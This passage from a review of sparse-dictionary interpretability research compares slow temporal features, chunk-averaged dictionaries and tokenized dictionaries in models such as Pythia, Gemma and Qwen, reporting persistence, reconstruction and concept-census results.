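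|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Slowest 1% | 0.703 | Ethnic diversity and discrimination |
| Pythia-160M | Slowest 1% | 0.369 | Banach spaces and polynomials |
| Pythia-160M | Fastest half | 0.054 | Words containing "white" |
| Pythia-160M | Fastest half | 0.048 | "U.S. Pat. No." |
| Gemma 2 2B | Slowest 1% | 0.918 | Cosmology |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fastest half | 0.00001 | "all of" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fastest half | 0.000002 | "In" at the start of a sentence |

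The researchers chose these examples from features with good automatic labels. The pattern has exceptions, such as a fast feature in Gemma that responds to the terms of software licences and one in Pythia that responds to web addresses. A context feature can have low persistence if it can fire again on every token, because the model's activation at each position already includes information from earlier text, so low persistence doesn't reliably identify single-token features.

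Automatic labels predicted the activations of fast features better than those of slow ones, with scores of 0.93 versus 0.84 in Pythia and 0.89 versus 0.79 in Gemma. This is expected if a word or phrase makes an easy label. Slow features did better at identifying a text's subject. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from several subjects into one text, a classifier could identify the current subject from the slowest features almost as well as from features chosen with the subject labels.

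Much of this ability probably comes from slow features firing again rather than from state they carry over from earlier tokens. Even the cosmology feature, with a persistence of 0.918, loses half its state in about eight tokens and nearly 99% in fifty. Before they are averaged over time, the slow features' activations are also less smooth than those of an ordinary dictionary.

The main drawback is reduced sparsity. About 22 features fire on each token, but between 400 and 500 have a state above zero, and the decoder uses all of them. An explanation of one activation can therefore involve many features that fired earlier. The extra states don't improve reconstruction. Explained variance is 0.93 in Pythia and 0.73 in Gemma, compared with 0.94 and 0.73 for ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries. When the decoder used only the 20 largest states, reconstruction stayed within the range of ordinary dictionaries.

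### One set of features for a whole passage

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., September 2026) encodes the average of the model's activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than encoding each token separately. Its Mean-Chunk dictionary reconstructs that average. Cross-Chunk instead predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately, and Joint-Chunk does both.

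Averaging weakens information about single tokens. Suppose each activation in a 128-token chunk is the sum of the same topic vector of length 1 and a token vector of length 1, with all the token vectors perpendicular to each other. In the average, the topic part still has length 1, but the token part has length $\sqrt{128}/128$, or about 0.09. Real texts repeat words, so averaging weakens common tokens less. Cross-Chunk filters the information further by rewarding only what helps predict the next passage.

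The researchers trained each dictionary on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features per dictionary. For a census of feature types, they drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and collected ten texts that strongly activate each feature. They used a language model to check whether a surface rule, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation pattern, explained at least eight of the texts, and whether a concept explained at least six. A feature passed if the concept was the better explanation and no surface rule was enough.

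In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. With samples of 1,000, this difference is far too large to be due to chance. Only 16.8% passed in the temporal dictionary, so rewarding similarity between neighbouring tokens didn't produce more concept features by this test. Features with no clear rule also fail, so the other 83% of BatchTopK features don't necessarily follow surface rules. The census also counts a feature for a person's name as a surface feature, however much information the model has stored about that person.

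A second test used passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another. The researchers chose one feature per dictionary to detect this kind of reasoning, then rewrote the passages without telltale words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from the two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. This supports the earlier evidence that many apparent reasoning features depend on wording. But the rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features, and no equivalent test removed the cues that activate Mean-Chunk's feature. On the original passages, the temporal dictionary had the highest detection rate across all five kinds of reasoning tested.

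Chunk-level features can't show which token mattered or what order the words came in. The average is also not a vector the model computes at any one position, so a researcher can't replace a token's activation with the reconstruction and measure the added loss. Wang and colleagues can still add a feature's direction at every position to influence the model's writing, and Mean-Chunk scored highest when they tested this. A chunk-level dictionary is much less precise than a token-level one for tracing how the model chooses its next token.

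### Whether token features are clutter

Dooms and Wilhelm developed their method after browsing Neuronpedia and finding that most features there were about tokens, not context. They see these features as clutter in a dictionary with limited space. Bhalla and colleagues think it more likely that dictionary training misses deeper concepts than that language models lack them.

There is good evidence that token features take up capacity that a dictionary could use for other features. In an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features, about a quarter resemble a vector from the tokenized dictionary's table, and the share reaches 66% in smaller dictionaries. These figures use a loose threshold for resemblance, a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. The tokenized dictionary's faster training shows that a table can replace much of what these features do.

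However, the information in these features comes from the model. Dooms and Wilhelm took the activation at the end of each 128-token text and found the most similar vector in the trained table. That vector belonged to the text's last token in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the layer. The ablation results also suggest that some token features affect the model's predictions. A researcher can ignore these features when identifying a text's topic but needs them to trace how "et" leads to "al".

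The table preserves this information but organises it differently. An ordinary dictionary can learn one feature for "weeks", "months" and "years", while the table has to store a separate vector for each. One reader of the online account pointed out that if the vectors for all number tokens are nearly the same, a later feature that seems to respond to the vector for "9" may only be detecting a number. Similar tokens do have similar vectors, and the median cosine similarity between a table vector and its closest neighbour is 0.89.

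A tokenized dictionary could also help settle whether "the" in mathematics is one feature in the model or two. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was (1.2, 1.6), and the combined feature had a lower penalty than separate features for the word and the subject. If the table supplies (1.2, 0) for "the", only (0, 1.6) remains. A general mathematics feature reconstructs that perfectly, so the combined feature no longer has an advantage. If combined features still appeared, that would suggest the model stores something specific to the combination. Dooms and Wilhelm expect fewer of them in tokenized dictionaries but haven't yet tested this.
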